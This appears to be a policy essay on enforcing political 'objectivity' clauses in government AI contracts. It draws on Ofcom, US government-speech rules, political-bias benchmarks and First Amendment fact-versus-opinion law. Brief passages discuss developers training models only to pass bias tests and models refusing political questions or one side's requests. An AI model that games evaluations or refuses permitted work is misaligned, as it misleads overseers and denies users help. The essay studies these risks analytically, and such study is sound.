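By then GB News had already asked the High Court to review the finding of a breach. A judge refused to stop Ofcom from deciding the penalty in the meantime, but Ofcom said it would not enforce the penalty until the court had ruled on the breach. GB News argued that it had planned a similar programme with Labour, which put its participation on hold after Ofcom announced the investigation. Mrs Justice Collins Rice upheld the finding in *GB News -v- OFCOM* (2026), saying "There was no plan B" (quoted in RadioToday, *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine*, 2026). She also refused permission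 to challenge the fine (Crane, *Anya Proops KC, Christopher Knight KC, David Glen and Raphael Hogarth in*, 2026). GB News is considering an appeal.

Ofcom could examine what GB News had done to get other views on air, without anyone having to measure how far Sunak's answers leaned to one side. A contracting officer could examine a vendor's efforts under GSA's clause in much the same way. But the judge also found that the channel had failed to achieve "a duly impartial outcome", whereas GSA's clause requires only efforts. A vendor with a good plan and a poor result would therefore be safer under that clause than a broadcaster in the same position would be under the British rules.

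Ofcom did worse with a narrower rule, which shows that even a narrow rule can fail over the meaning of an ordinary word like "news". The rule generally bars politicians from reading the news in news programmes. Ofcom found that GB News had broken its rules by letting Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP, present breaking news during his regular show. *A fine old mess* (Stanley, 2026) recounts how GB News persuaded the High Court to quash that finding in February 2025. Ofcom explained in guidance the following month that the specific ban covers only news programmes, and that the general impartiality duty applies when a politician reads news in another kind of programme.

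Ofcom also attracts criticism from both sides. Tettenborn thought Ofcom was wrong to penalise a programme in which sceptical voters questioned the prime minister. Mortimer (2026), in *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News*, reported the opposite complaint, that Ofcom was too lenient with GB News. Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, argued that Ofcom misunderstood the law. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) announced in November that a judge had let the group challenge Ofcom's refusal to investigate another channel, TalkTV, partly over claims that it had misrepresented facts.

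Congress could not simply apply Ofcom's broadcasting code to chatbots. British law lets the government restrict broadcasters to protect fair democratic debate. In the United States, *Red Lion* upheld fairness rules for broadcasters because frequencies were scarce, and language models have no equivalent shortage. But an agency has more freedom to use Ofcom's methods for a product it is buying.

### Rules for the government's own words

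Four American rules apply to the government itself, and they matter here because agencies use purchased models to write letters, leaflets and web pages.

In 2000, in what is usually called the Information Quality Act, Congress told OMB to write guidelines on the quality of the information that agencies publish. OMB's guidelines, issued in 2002, define objectivity much more carefully than any of the AI clauses do. In substance, information must be accurate, reliable and unbiased, and agencies must use sound methods to produce their data and analysis. In presentation, it must be accurate, clear, complete and unbiased, and appear in its proper context. An agency that published a correct crime figure for one unusual month, without saying the month was unusual, could meet the standard for substance but fail the one for presentation.

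People affected by an error can ask the agency to correct it and can appeal a refusal, but the agency also decides the appeal. When the Salt Institute, a trade association, sued over official advice on salt and blood pressure, the Fourth Circuit held that the act gives outsiders no legal right to accurate information (*Salt Institute v. Leavitt*, 2006). Most other courts have agreed. The guidelines also exclude correspondence with individuals, which might exempt a chatbot's replies.

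Congress has also banned unauthorised spending on "publicity or propaganda" since the early 1950s, again without defining the words. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, applies the ban to self-praise by an agency, purely partisan material, and covert propaganda, which hides that the government produced it.

In 2004, GAO applied these categories to publicity for a new Medicare law. It decided that a flyer and some advertisements were legal despite notable omissions. But the government had also sent television stations ready-made news reports, in which a hired narrator signed off like a journalist. GAO found these reports to be covert propaganda because viewers could not tell who had made them.

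GAO cannot punish an agency, and the executive branch doesn't have to accept its interpretation of the law. In 2005, the Justice Department argued that purely informational material was legal even if the government hid its role, and the White House told agencies to follow the department's view. Congress responded with a law requiring agencies to identify themselves in such material.

The Hatch Act of 1939 has the clearest definition of the four. It restricts federal employees' political activity, which regulations define as activity directed toward the success or failure of a party, partisan group or candidate for partisan office. An official can usually send an email from work praising a senator's farm bill, but breaks the law if the email urges people to vote for the senator.

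The Office of Special Counsel investigates complaints under the Hatch Act and advises employees who are unsure about the rules. It can take cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can fine, suspend or dismiss employees. In 1973, the Supreme Court rejected an argument that the act was too vague, partly because employees could get this advice beforehand. Enforcement is weakest against senior officials. In 2019, the special counsel recommended that Trump dismiss his adviser Kellyanne Conway for repeated violations, and Trump refused. In February 2025, he dismissed a later special counsel, Hampton Dellinger.

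The fourth rule is in the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Committees of outside advisers must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work they do. Judges have never agreed on whether courts can enforce this requirement. In 1989, consumer groups complained to the D.C. Circuit that a committee on food safety had no consumer advocates. One of the three judges thought the committee was balanced enough, and another thought it broke the law. The third, Laurence Silberman, thought courts could not decide the question, because there are almost endless points of view and choosing among them is a political judgment.

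In a 2008 case about trade committees, the Ninth Circuit took much the same position as Silberman. But in 2020, Judge John Bates ruled against a commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement, and ordered it to stop work until it complied. A judge can tell that a one-sided committee is unbalanced without having a theory of perfect balance.

### What made a rule enforceable

| Rule | What officials look for | Who decides | How it fared |
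|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness doctrine | No reasonable chance for opposing views | FCC, then courts | Upheld in 1969; abandoned in 1987 |
| Public broadcasting duty | Lack of "objectivity and balance" | The corporation's directors and Congress | Not enforceable in court |
| Ofcom's code | Lack of due accuracy or due impartiality | Ofcom, then courts | Fines upheld, some findings quashed |
| Information Quality Act | Errors or bias in substance or presentation | The agency that published the information | Most courts refuse to intervene |
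| Propaganda ban | Self-praise, purely partisan material, hidden authorship | GAO | Findings published, but agencies may reject them |
| Hatch Act | Activity for or against a party or candidate | Special counsel and board | Penalties for staff; weak against senior aides |
| Advisory committee rule | Unbalanced points of view | Courts, if they accept the case | Judges disagree |

Narrowly defined rules seem easier to enforce, though seven rules are too few to prove much, and they differ in many other ways. An official can tell whether an email asks for votes, or whether a station offered Cook a chance to reply, without deciding what a fair account of politics would contain.

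Narrow definitions are not enough, though, and they aren't always necessary. An outside decision-maker with real powers seems to matter more. The Information Quality Act's guidelines contain a detailed definition, but hardly anyone can enforce it because agencies judge their own work. Ofcom has made a much vaguer standard work because it can investigate broadcasters, fine them and defend its reasons before a judge.

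The fairness doctrine is the main counterexample. The FCC was independent of the stations it judged, and for decades it published the reasons for its rulings. Those rulings helped the doctrine survive the vagueness challenge in *Red Lion*, but they did not stop stations from avoiding controversy or settle what counted as good coverage.

Narrow rules also allow much bias. GAO allowed a Medicare flyer that left out important information, and the Hatch Act lets officials promote one side of almost any policy as long as they don't campaign. A contract with similarly narrow prohibitions would be easy to enforce, but it would still allow most of the slant that worries the government's critics and supporters.

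### From programmes to millions of answers

An agency could easily adapt some of these prohibitions. It could forbid a model from urging people to vote for a candidate unless the user asked for campaign material, or from presenting a paid message as its own neutral advice. An official could recognise either violation from a single answer. A model that produces millions of answers may occasionally break almost any rule, so a sensible clause would require the vendor to fix repeated faults rather than treat every bad answer as a breach.

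Balance over time is much harder to adapt to chatbots. A television viewer can watch Sunak one week and his opponent the next, but a person who asks a chatbot about the minimum wage usually sees one answer and never sees the answers other people get. If the chatbot gave half its users a left-wing answer and half a right-wing one, every user would get a slanted answer even though the output was balanced overall. The agency therefore has to judge individual answers as well as the pattern across them.

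The FCC's experience also suggests how developers might respond to a strict neutrality clause. Stations refused advertisements on disputed issues to avoid giving the other side free time, and a developer could train its model to refuse political questions for the same kind of reason. The fairness doctrine included a duty to cover controversial issues partly to prevent this, although the FCC concluded that stations did only the minimum. A clause for an assistant that helps staff analyse policy would need a similar duty to answer, and officials would have to check for evasive answers as well as refusals.

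Ofcom's idea of what is "due" could work well for models because it depends on context. A user who requests a speech for one side expects it to be partisan, while someone who asks a benefits chatbot about a contested policy probably expects a fair summary. An agency could write down these expectations for each use before it buys a model. It could also adopt Ofcom's separation between accuracy and impartiality, though applying it to a model's answers raises other problems.

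The process is harder to copy. A contracting officer works for the customer, so a vendor does not get an independent decision until it appeals to a board or court. The Sunak dispute took nearly three years to reach judgment, and a developer would probably replace a model several times in that period. An agency could instead ask a reviewer outside the purchasing office to examine disputed answers within a few weeks.

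The agency could also publish the reviewer's reasons, with confidential details removed. If the reviewer found that an answer about the minimum wage was unfair because it left out the main opposing evidence, the next vendor would know what to avoid, even if it used a different model. Over time, these decisions could make the meaning of "objectivity" more precise, as past rulings did for the standards of the FCC and Ofcom. The agency would still have to keep some of its test questions secret.

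## Can an agency measure whether a model is neutral?

An outside reviewer can settle a dispute about one answer by reading it, but an agency whose model drafts thousands of letters also needs tests to learn how the model behaves across all of them. Researchers and AI companies have built many tests of political slant since 2023. The same model can do well on one test and badly on another, partly because their designers had different ideas of neutrality.

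Suppose people ask a model about raising the minimum wage. It could count as neutral because:

- it writes equally good cases for and against a rise when users ask for them (equal treatment);
- Democrats and Republicans both find its answers fair (approval across parties);
- it explains the arguments but gives no opinion of its own (refusal to take sides);
- its position is close to the average voter's (closeness to average opinion).

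These ideas can conflict. If most voters want a rise, a model that recommends one is close to average opinion but has taken a side.

### Political questionnaires

Early tests of models used questionnaires written for people. A popular one is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". For each statement, the respondent chooses one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A formula turns the answers into a position on two scales, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian). The centre of this chart doesn't mark the average opinion of any particular country, so a score there doesn't establish that a model is neutral.

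Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed that these positions are unreliable. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed had pressed models to pick one of the four answers. When they removed that pressure, three of the four GPT models they tested never gave a valid answer. When they reworded the question in ten minor ways, two of the wordings put GPT-3.5 at positions further apart on the chart than Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's.

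Röttger and his colleagues also had two models write short pieces, such as blog posts, giving an opinion on each statement. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in the written one. They concluded that researchers should test models on tasks people use them for, and limit their claims to those tasks.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the quiz to eight models in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format shifted the results. The researchers also worked out the quiz's scoring formula and found that random answers average out at the centre. An agency that required a central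 score might therefore buy the model whose answers depended least on the questions.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) instead compares the votes that models predicted with how parties had voted in parliament. This makes a model's position much easier to interpret, but somebody still has to decide which position counts as neutral.

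### Asking people from both parties

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions, without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 of these judgments.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven companies. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which people rated on average as statistically indistinguishable from neutral. In one answer that people rated as left-leaning, an Alibaba model said that abolishing the death penalty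 "promotes fairness" and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted and trusted them more.

This method treats neutrality as approval across parties. Its great advantage is that no official or company decides what is fair, and a lean that Democrats also notice is hard to dismiss as a Republican grievance. But Hall acknowledged that an answer may seem neutral without being correct, and vice versa. He also said that surveys this large cost too much to run regularly. An agency could afford a smaller one, in which a few hundred people rate a benefits chatbot's answers before the chatbot opens to the public.

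### Comparing mirrored requests

The paired-prompt test that Vought gave agencies as an example checks for equal treatment. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the best-known version. In one pair, the testers ask a model to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and for the Republicans'. A second model, the grader, compares the two answers for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score. The grader also records refusals and how often the model mentions opposing views.

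Anthropic tested models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Sonnet 4.5 was the grader, so an Anthropic model graded both itself and competitors' models. To check its grades, Anthropic had other models grade some of the same pairs. GPT-5's grades matched Sonnet's 92% of the time and Opus 4.1's matched 94% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time.

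Graders can agree and still be wrong. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. An agency would want to catch such evasions when only one side receives them.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, designed a stricter test in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They matched 50 left-coded subjects with 50 right-coded ones, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, and told models to argue that each was good, bad, right or wrong. They phrased each request in five ways, which produced 1,000 pairs of requests.

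One score, Sentiment Consistency, measures whether the model uses the same tone and framing for both subjects. The grader looks for 38 techniques, including loaded words and demanding more proof from one side. The other score, Helpfulness Consistency, measures whether the model does what the user asks. A model must score well on both, because one that hedges every answer can score highly on Sentiment Consistency without helping the user. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam, offering a narrower critique instead.

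Phan and colleagues also ran Anthropic's public test on some of the same models:

| Model | Anthropic's test | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

GPT-5.5 scored 90% on one test of equal treatment and 38% on another. The 38% is an average of marks on a three-point scale, so it doesn't mean that 62% of the pairs were biased. But an official who saw only one of these scores could easily conclude that the model was nearly perfect or badly slanted. Developers have released newer models since Phan and colleagues published these scores in May.

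The main weakness of this stricter test is its choice of pairs. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal are a reasonable match, but "systemic racism" and "rugged individualism" aren't opposites, and neither are "empathy" and "logic". A model that criticises one item in such a pair more harshly may be applying the same standard to two different things.

Two answers always differ somewhat, even when a model is fair. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of how models handle international disputes, accounts for this by including control pairs and counting as bias only the extra difference that appears when the countries change. It reports that one Qwen model rejected the premise of the request for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of pairs. For most of the other models, this happened in at most 2.8% of pairs.

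### Grading one answer at a time

OpenAI's test mostly treats neutrality as refusal to take sides. For each of 100 topics, the company wrote five questions, ranging from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) explains that a grader, GPT-5 thinking, then looks for five faults in each answer:

- dismissing the user's view;
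- echoing and amplifying it;
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering only one side when the user didn't ask for that;
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

The grader combines these into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier ones, which scored 0.138 at worst. Angry liberal questions pulled the models further from objectivity than angry conservative ones did. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so if an agency required a perfect score, no model would qualify.

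OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most people aren't asking ChatGPT about politics, so the rate could be much higher for an assistant that answers letters about immigration policy.

Grading each answer separately avoids having to find a fair opposite to compare it with. But the grader has to know which views a balanced answer should include, and its own slant could affect that judgment.

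### Testing ordinary writing

Most people who want help with writing ask for something like a blog post about carbon emissions and accept what the model writes, rather than asking for a position on a scale or an essay for each party. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tests models with such requests. It combines 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues, both taken from real conversations with chatbots. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, which makes 2.49 million prompts.

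In November 2024 they ran about a quarter of these on eight models, collecting five answers to each. One of the models, Llama-3.1 70B, also labelled all the answers, including its own, on a scale from entirely favourable to entirely critical. When the wording was neutral, GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half its answers on 180 of the 212 issues. On 111 of those 180, it leaned clearly for or against.

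Some of these leanings are welcome, such as opposing domestic violence. But GPT-4o-mini also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, which divide Americans. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues where Röttger and colleagues could compare them with voters. Democrats were split almost evenly on the death penalty, while every model clearly opposed it. However, the voters were volunteers on a website, so they may not represent either party well.

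The comparison with voters depends on the assumption that neutrality means closeness to average opinion, but the rest of the test doesn't. An agency could replace the templates with its own letters and summaries, and count how often the model takes a side without being asked. This would measure something close to what GSA calls "unsolicited ideological content", and is probably the most useful approach for an office assistant.

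### Why Grok passed one test and failed another

Grok's results show how far two ideas of neutrality can diverge. Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test in November 2025. Hall and his colleagues had repeated their survey with models released by late summer that year, and people rated Grok the most left-slanted. Hall reported this in *AI's Political Architecture* but didn't say there which version of Grok they had tested.

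Both results can be right because Anthropic mainly tested whether a model helps each side when a user asks, while Hall's team asked open questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. A model can write excellent essays for and against abolition and still recommend abolition when someone asks what the country should do. An agency should care more about the essays if it is buying a speechwriting tool, and more about the answer to the open question if it is buying a public chatbot.

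Hall also objected to companies grading themselves. He argued that a model may fail to detect a slant it shares, that models' grades often differ from Americans' judgments of the same answers, and that the public won't trust the results anyway. The point about trust is the strongest in a contract dispute, because neither side would accept a score from the other side's model. Hall discloses that he advises Meta, which makes Llama, on unrelated matters.

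### Why perfect neutrality is impossible

A better test would not settle which idea of neutrality is right. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that there is no neutral point on the political spectrum, since moderate views are political too. Silence isn't neutral either, because it helps whichever side is already stronger. There are also technical obstacles, because developers train models on text and ratings from people who have opinions, and a model that is balanced on average can still give a slanted answer.

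"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" proposes eight approaches. For a single answer, a model can refuse, talk around the question, present every reasonable view, or take a side and label the slant. A whole system can treat all users and topics alike, reflect each user's politics, or come with a published account of its biases. The eighth approach is a market with many models that have different political leanings.

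Several of these would work poorly for a government. A benefits chatbot that reflected each user's politics would give applicants with different politics different accounts of the same policy. A varied market doesn't help someone who can only use the agency's chatbot. Presenting every reasonable view works well for a contested policy, though somebody has to decide which views are reasonable.

A model can also be too balanced when a question deserves a direct answer. Fisher and colleagues asked models questions about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought should be answered directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded with a range of views 68.8% of the time. The researchers used GPT-4o to label the answers, and people who checked a sample agreed with 75% of its labels.

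An agency can choose the approximation of neutrality that suits a particular job and test the model for that. The case against perfect neutrality is convincing, but a contract doesn't need a perfectly neutral model.

### What 67 flagged answers prove

Automatic graders make mistakes, and these matter most when real bias is rare. Suppose an agency runs 1,000 mirrored pairs, and the model treats the two sides unequally in 20 of them, or 2%. The grader catches 90% of the unequal pairs but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 18 of the 20 unequal pairs and 49 of the 980 equal ones, so 73% of its 67 flags are false alarms.

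The total is misleading as well. It suggests that the model is unfair in 6.7% of pairs, more than three times the true figure, and a perfectly fair model would still get 50 flags from this grader. An agency that knows how often its grader errs can correct for this:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In this example, the corrected estimate is (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), or 2%, which is the right answer. But a small error in the assumed false alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. If the agency thought the rate was 4%, it would estimate that 3.1% of pairs were unequal, and if it thought the rate was 6%, it would estimate 0.8%. The agency can only learn the rate by comparing the grader's judgments with those of people, who often disagree with each other.

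These numbers are hypothetical, but they don't assume an unusually inaccurate grader. Anthropic's grader disagreed with the other two models on 6% to 8% of pairs, and at least one grader was wrong in each of those cases.

A grader may also make more mistakes about one side than the other. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), models classified news articles by political slant. They often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A grader with the same weakness would often flag fair answers as left-wing and miss many right-wing ones.

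An official who suspended a contract because of the 67 flags would be relying mostly on false alarms, since 49 of the flags were wrong. GSA's clause allows a suspension at any time, but if the agency then terminated for cause, the vendor's lawyer would cite those errors first in challenging the decision.

The agency can avoid most of this trouble by having people read the 67 pairs, which might take a day or two. A second automatic grader with the same error rates would cut the list to about 19 pairs, including two or three false alarms, but only if the two graders' mistakes were unrelated. They probably wouldn't be, because developers train many models on similar text.

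Even the 18 real cases may not show a political slant. If half favour the left and half the right, the model is inconsistent but not partisan. If all 18 favour the same side and most concern the minimum wage, the agency has found a specific fault it can ask the vendor to fix.

The same grader is much more useful when a model is badly slanted. If 30% of the pairs were unequal, it would flag 305, and only 35 of those (11%) would be false alarms. The test can identify such a model fairly reliably, but it can't do much to distinguish a model that scores 94% from one that scores 96%.

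### What a fair audit needs

An audit should test and record the exact model version the agency uses. Grok 4 scored 96% when Anthropic ran its test, and Grok 4.3 scored 53% when Phan and colleagues ran the same test. Some of that gap may come from differences in how the two teams ran it, but an agency can't assume that a new version will behave like the old one.

The audit also has to include the system prompt that the agency's staff or the public will encounter, because the prompt can change the results. When Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's public system prompt to Opus 4.7, its Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) points out that federal rules treat disclosure of the system prompt as optional. Auditors can partly get round this by testing through the chat window that users see, although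 having the prompt would help them explain what they find.

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single run isn't enough. Anthropic warns that its scores may vary between runs by more than the reported margins of error. The test's set-up can also affect the score. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7, while Phan and colleagues got 90% on the same public test. An agency should repeat each question, vary the wording, and publish a range instead of a single score. For a chatbot, it should also test longer conversations, since Anthropic's test and Phan's both stop after one answer.

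People with different politics should then check every flagged pair, without knowing which vendor made the model. They should also read a random sample of the pairs that the grader passed, to estimate how much bias it missed.

Before the agency acts, the vendor should see the questions, the answers, the grader's instructions and the reviewers' reasons, and have a few weeks to reply. The vendor might show that the questions in a pair didn't truly mirror each other, that the evidence was stronger on one side, or that the slant came from a document the agency had uploaded.

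None of this establishes what score is good enough. The agency should choose the test and the pass mark and state both in the solicitation. Alternatively, it could compare bidders with each other. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes this approach to detect differences between providers without agreeing on a neutral answer. The comparison could help an agency choose between five models, but it is a poor basis for punishing a vendor, because the most left-wing of the five may still be quite close to the others.

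### Secret questions and fair notice

GSA reserves the right to run its own benchmarks, and keeping the questions secret makes it harder for developers to train a model just to score well on them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes how researchers used the categories in Anthropic's public test to generate 3,240 new pairs for training a model. They wanted to make the model more even-handed, but a developer that only wanted a better score could do much the same.

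Training a model to do well on tests can be legitimate. Phan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts quite different from Anthropic's. Its score on Anthropic's test rose from 82% to 98%, so it had apparently learned something general. The danger is that a model improves only on the kind of question in the test. For example, it might write perfectly matched essays for opposing views but still take sides in ordinary letters.

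If an agency hides its test questions, grading instructions and pass mark, a vendor can't know what standard of "objectivity" it has to meet until it fails. Secrecy also makes it easier for officials to choose questions that embarrass a company they dislike.

An agency can disclose its standard while keeping most of its test questions secret. Before it buys, it could publish the topics, the grading instructions, the grader's known error rates, the pass mark and perhaps a tenth of the questions. It would deposit a dated copy of the rest with someone outside the purchasing office, such as its inspector general, so that nobody could change the questions after seeing the results. If it acted against a vendor, it would disclose every question it had relied on and stop using those questions.

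This would use up questions, but new ones are easy to generate. Combining templates with issues, as Röttger and colleagues did, produces thousands of new prompts in minutes. Checking that the new pairs are fair takes much longer, and if an agency skipped that step, the next vendor could easily object to the test.

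## Can a clause separate factual accuracy from ideological stance?

Before an agency can grade a model's answers, it has to know which sentences can be right or wrong and which only take a side. Trump's order treats truth-seeking and ideological neutrality as separate matters. GSA dropped the neutrality duty from its clause but kept the word "objectivity", which could cover both. Judges had long distinguished fact from opinion before governments bought language models, mostly in disputes about newspapers and compulsory notices.

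### What somebody could prove false

In 1974, a wrestling match between two Ohio high schools ended in a brawl. Michael Milkovich, the home team's coach, testified about it at an athletics hearing and later in court. A sports columnist then wrote that anyone who had attended the match knew Milkovich had lied under oath. Milkovich sued for defamation, and the newspaper argued that the column was opinion.

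In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held 7–2 that opinion has no separate exemption from defamation law. At least when someone sues the press over a subject of public concern, the test is whether the statement is "provable as false". Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a person who says "In my opinion Mayor Jones is a liar" may be liable, because the sentence implies facts that a court could check. Accusing the mayor of "abysmal ignorance" for accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin would not make the speaker liable, because no evidence could settle the matter. The column in the case implied that Milkovich had lied under oath, which a court could check by comparing his testimony at two hearings.

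Rehnquist added that a speaker can imply a falsehood by basing an opinion on incomplete facts. Chatbots can likewise mislead people by leaving things out.

People who accept the test can still disagree about a particular sentence. Justice William Brennan agreed with the majority's rule but dissented because he thought readers would see that the columnist was only guessing. Ohio's highest court had already called the same column fact in 1984 and opinion in 1986, in separate lawsuits.

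An agency could still borrow the test. An official who complained about an answer's accuracy would have to point to a sentence and show that it was false. This would allow a complaint about "The minimum wage has not risen since 2009" if Congress had raised it since, but not about "The minimum wage is unfair to small businesses," which is an opinion.

### Why a true statement can be controversial

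When governments force businesses to state facts, judges consider whether the information is uncontroversial as well as true. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a rule that lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services had to warn clients about costs they might still owe. The justices thought the lawyer who challenged the rule had little interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of his services.

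California tried to rely on that reasoning when it required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost family planning, including abortion, along with a telephone number. Although the information was true, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the clinics, 5–4, in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the *Zauderer* test did not apply, because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic."

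The subject of abortion alone can't explain that result. In 1992 the Court had upheld a Pennsylvania law that made doctors describe an abortion's risks and the probable age of the fetus before performing one. Thomas distinguished that law because it was part of getting a patient's consent to a procedure, while the California clinics had to display their notice to everyone, whether or not they offered any procedure. A true sentence can therefore be controversial because of where the government requires it. If a contract made a chatbot add a correct figure about crimes by immigrants to every answer about visas, the answers would favor one side.

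Before 2018, some courts asked only whether a compulsory statement was true. *The Demise of Zauderer* (2019) argues that the majority changed this by letting even indisputable facts fall outside the lenient test. Fowler's *The "Uncontroversial" Controversy in Compelled Commercial Disclosures* found that lower courts disagreed about what "uncontroversial" means. Sokhansanj and Arnold's *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026) gives examples from the Ninth Circuit. In 2019 the court upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones, despite scientific disagreement, because the warning did not require shops to take sides in a heated political fight. Later panels rejected cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

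NIFLA, which won the 2018 case, wants a third meaning of "controversial." Its *Brief of Amicus Curiae National Institute of Family and Life Advocates* (2026) supports a church preschool that California requires to tell parents that children may attend religious services of their choice. The Ninth Circuit allowed the notice, but NIFLA argued that the notice was controversial to a ministry whose mission is to teach its own faith. If a speaker's objection were enough to make a fact controversial, almost any fact could qualify. Thomas has suggested that the Court reconsider *Zauderer* altogether, according to AEI.

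Asking a company about its policies raises a related problem. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The state called this a transparency measure about a product. Judge Milan Smith (2024), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, asked "transparency into what?" and reasoned that saying whether a post about election fraud is misinformation expresses a political view. He also objected that a company would have to "recast its content-moderation practices in language prescribed by the State."

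Smith's example of a sensitive fact was the party membership of a company's managers. Some customers would like to know it, but a state can't demand it just by calling it product information. He suggested milder alternatives, such as publishing a sample of removed posts without explaining why they were removed, but his court did not decide whether a law requiring that would be constitutional.

All these cases concern duties that a government imposed by law, whereas a vendor accepts its duties by signing a contract. After *Rust*, an agency also has wide freedom to describe the product it wants. So a clause about a purchased model will not fail merely because its subject is controversial. But the cases suggest that contract writers should ask for facts rather than admissions of wrongdoing, and should not assume that a true answer is neutral.

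### Six kinds of answer

A contracting officer applying these distinctions will find that some prompts have checkable answers, while others have almost nothing to check.

| Kind of behaviour | Sample prompt | Can an official check accuracy? | Against what? | Does stance remain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled fact with political weight | "Who won the 2020 presidential election?" | Yes | Official record of electoral votes | Very little, mostly in tone |
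| Disputed empirical question | "Do voter identification laws lower turnout?" | Partly | Reviews of the research | Yes, in how certain the answer sounds |
| Value question | "Should the country abolish the death penalty?" | Only the supporting facts | Nothing, for the conclusion | Yes, it is most of the answer |
| Choice of terms | "Draft a notice for people who entered the country unlawfully." | Only whether a term fits | Statutes or the agency's style guide | Yes |
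| Selection and emphasis | "Summarise these 4,000 comments on our proposed rule." | Each sentence, and some omissions | The comments themselves | Yes, in what the summary leaves out |
| Refusal | "Write a speech against stricter gun laws." | No | The reply to the opposite request | Yes, if the model helps only one side |

A politically charged fact can be checked as well as any other. A model that correctly answers the question about the 2020 election does not favour Democrats, even though many Republicans dislike the answer.

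On a disputed question, a model can be inaccurate by endorsing one side when the research is mixed, or by calling the question open when nearly all the good studies agree. An official can find either error by comparing the answer with a recent review of the research. But reviews also conflict, so someone has to choose which ones to use.

Word choice is harder to judge because every option may be accurate. Federal immigration law uses "alien", some agencies have preferred "noncitizen", and newspapers disagree about "undocumented" and "illegal". The statute is a good authority for what a word means in law, but a writer who uses the statutory term in a friendly letter still signals a stance. An agency can choose the term for a notice it issues, since the notice is its own speech, and then nobody should hold the vendor responsible for the choice.

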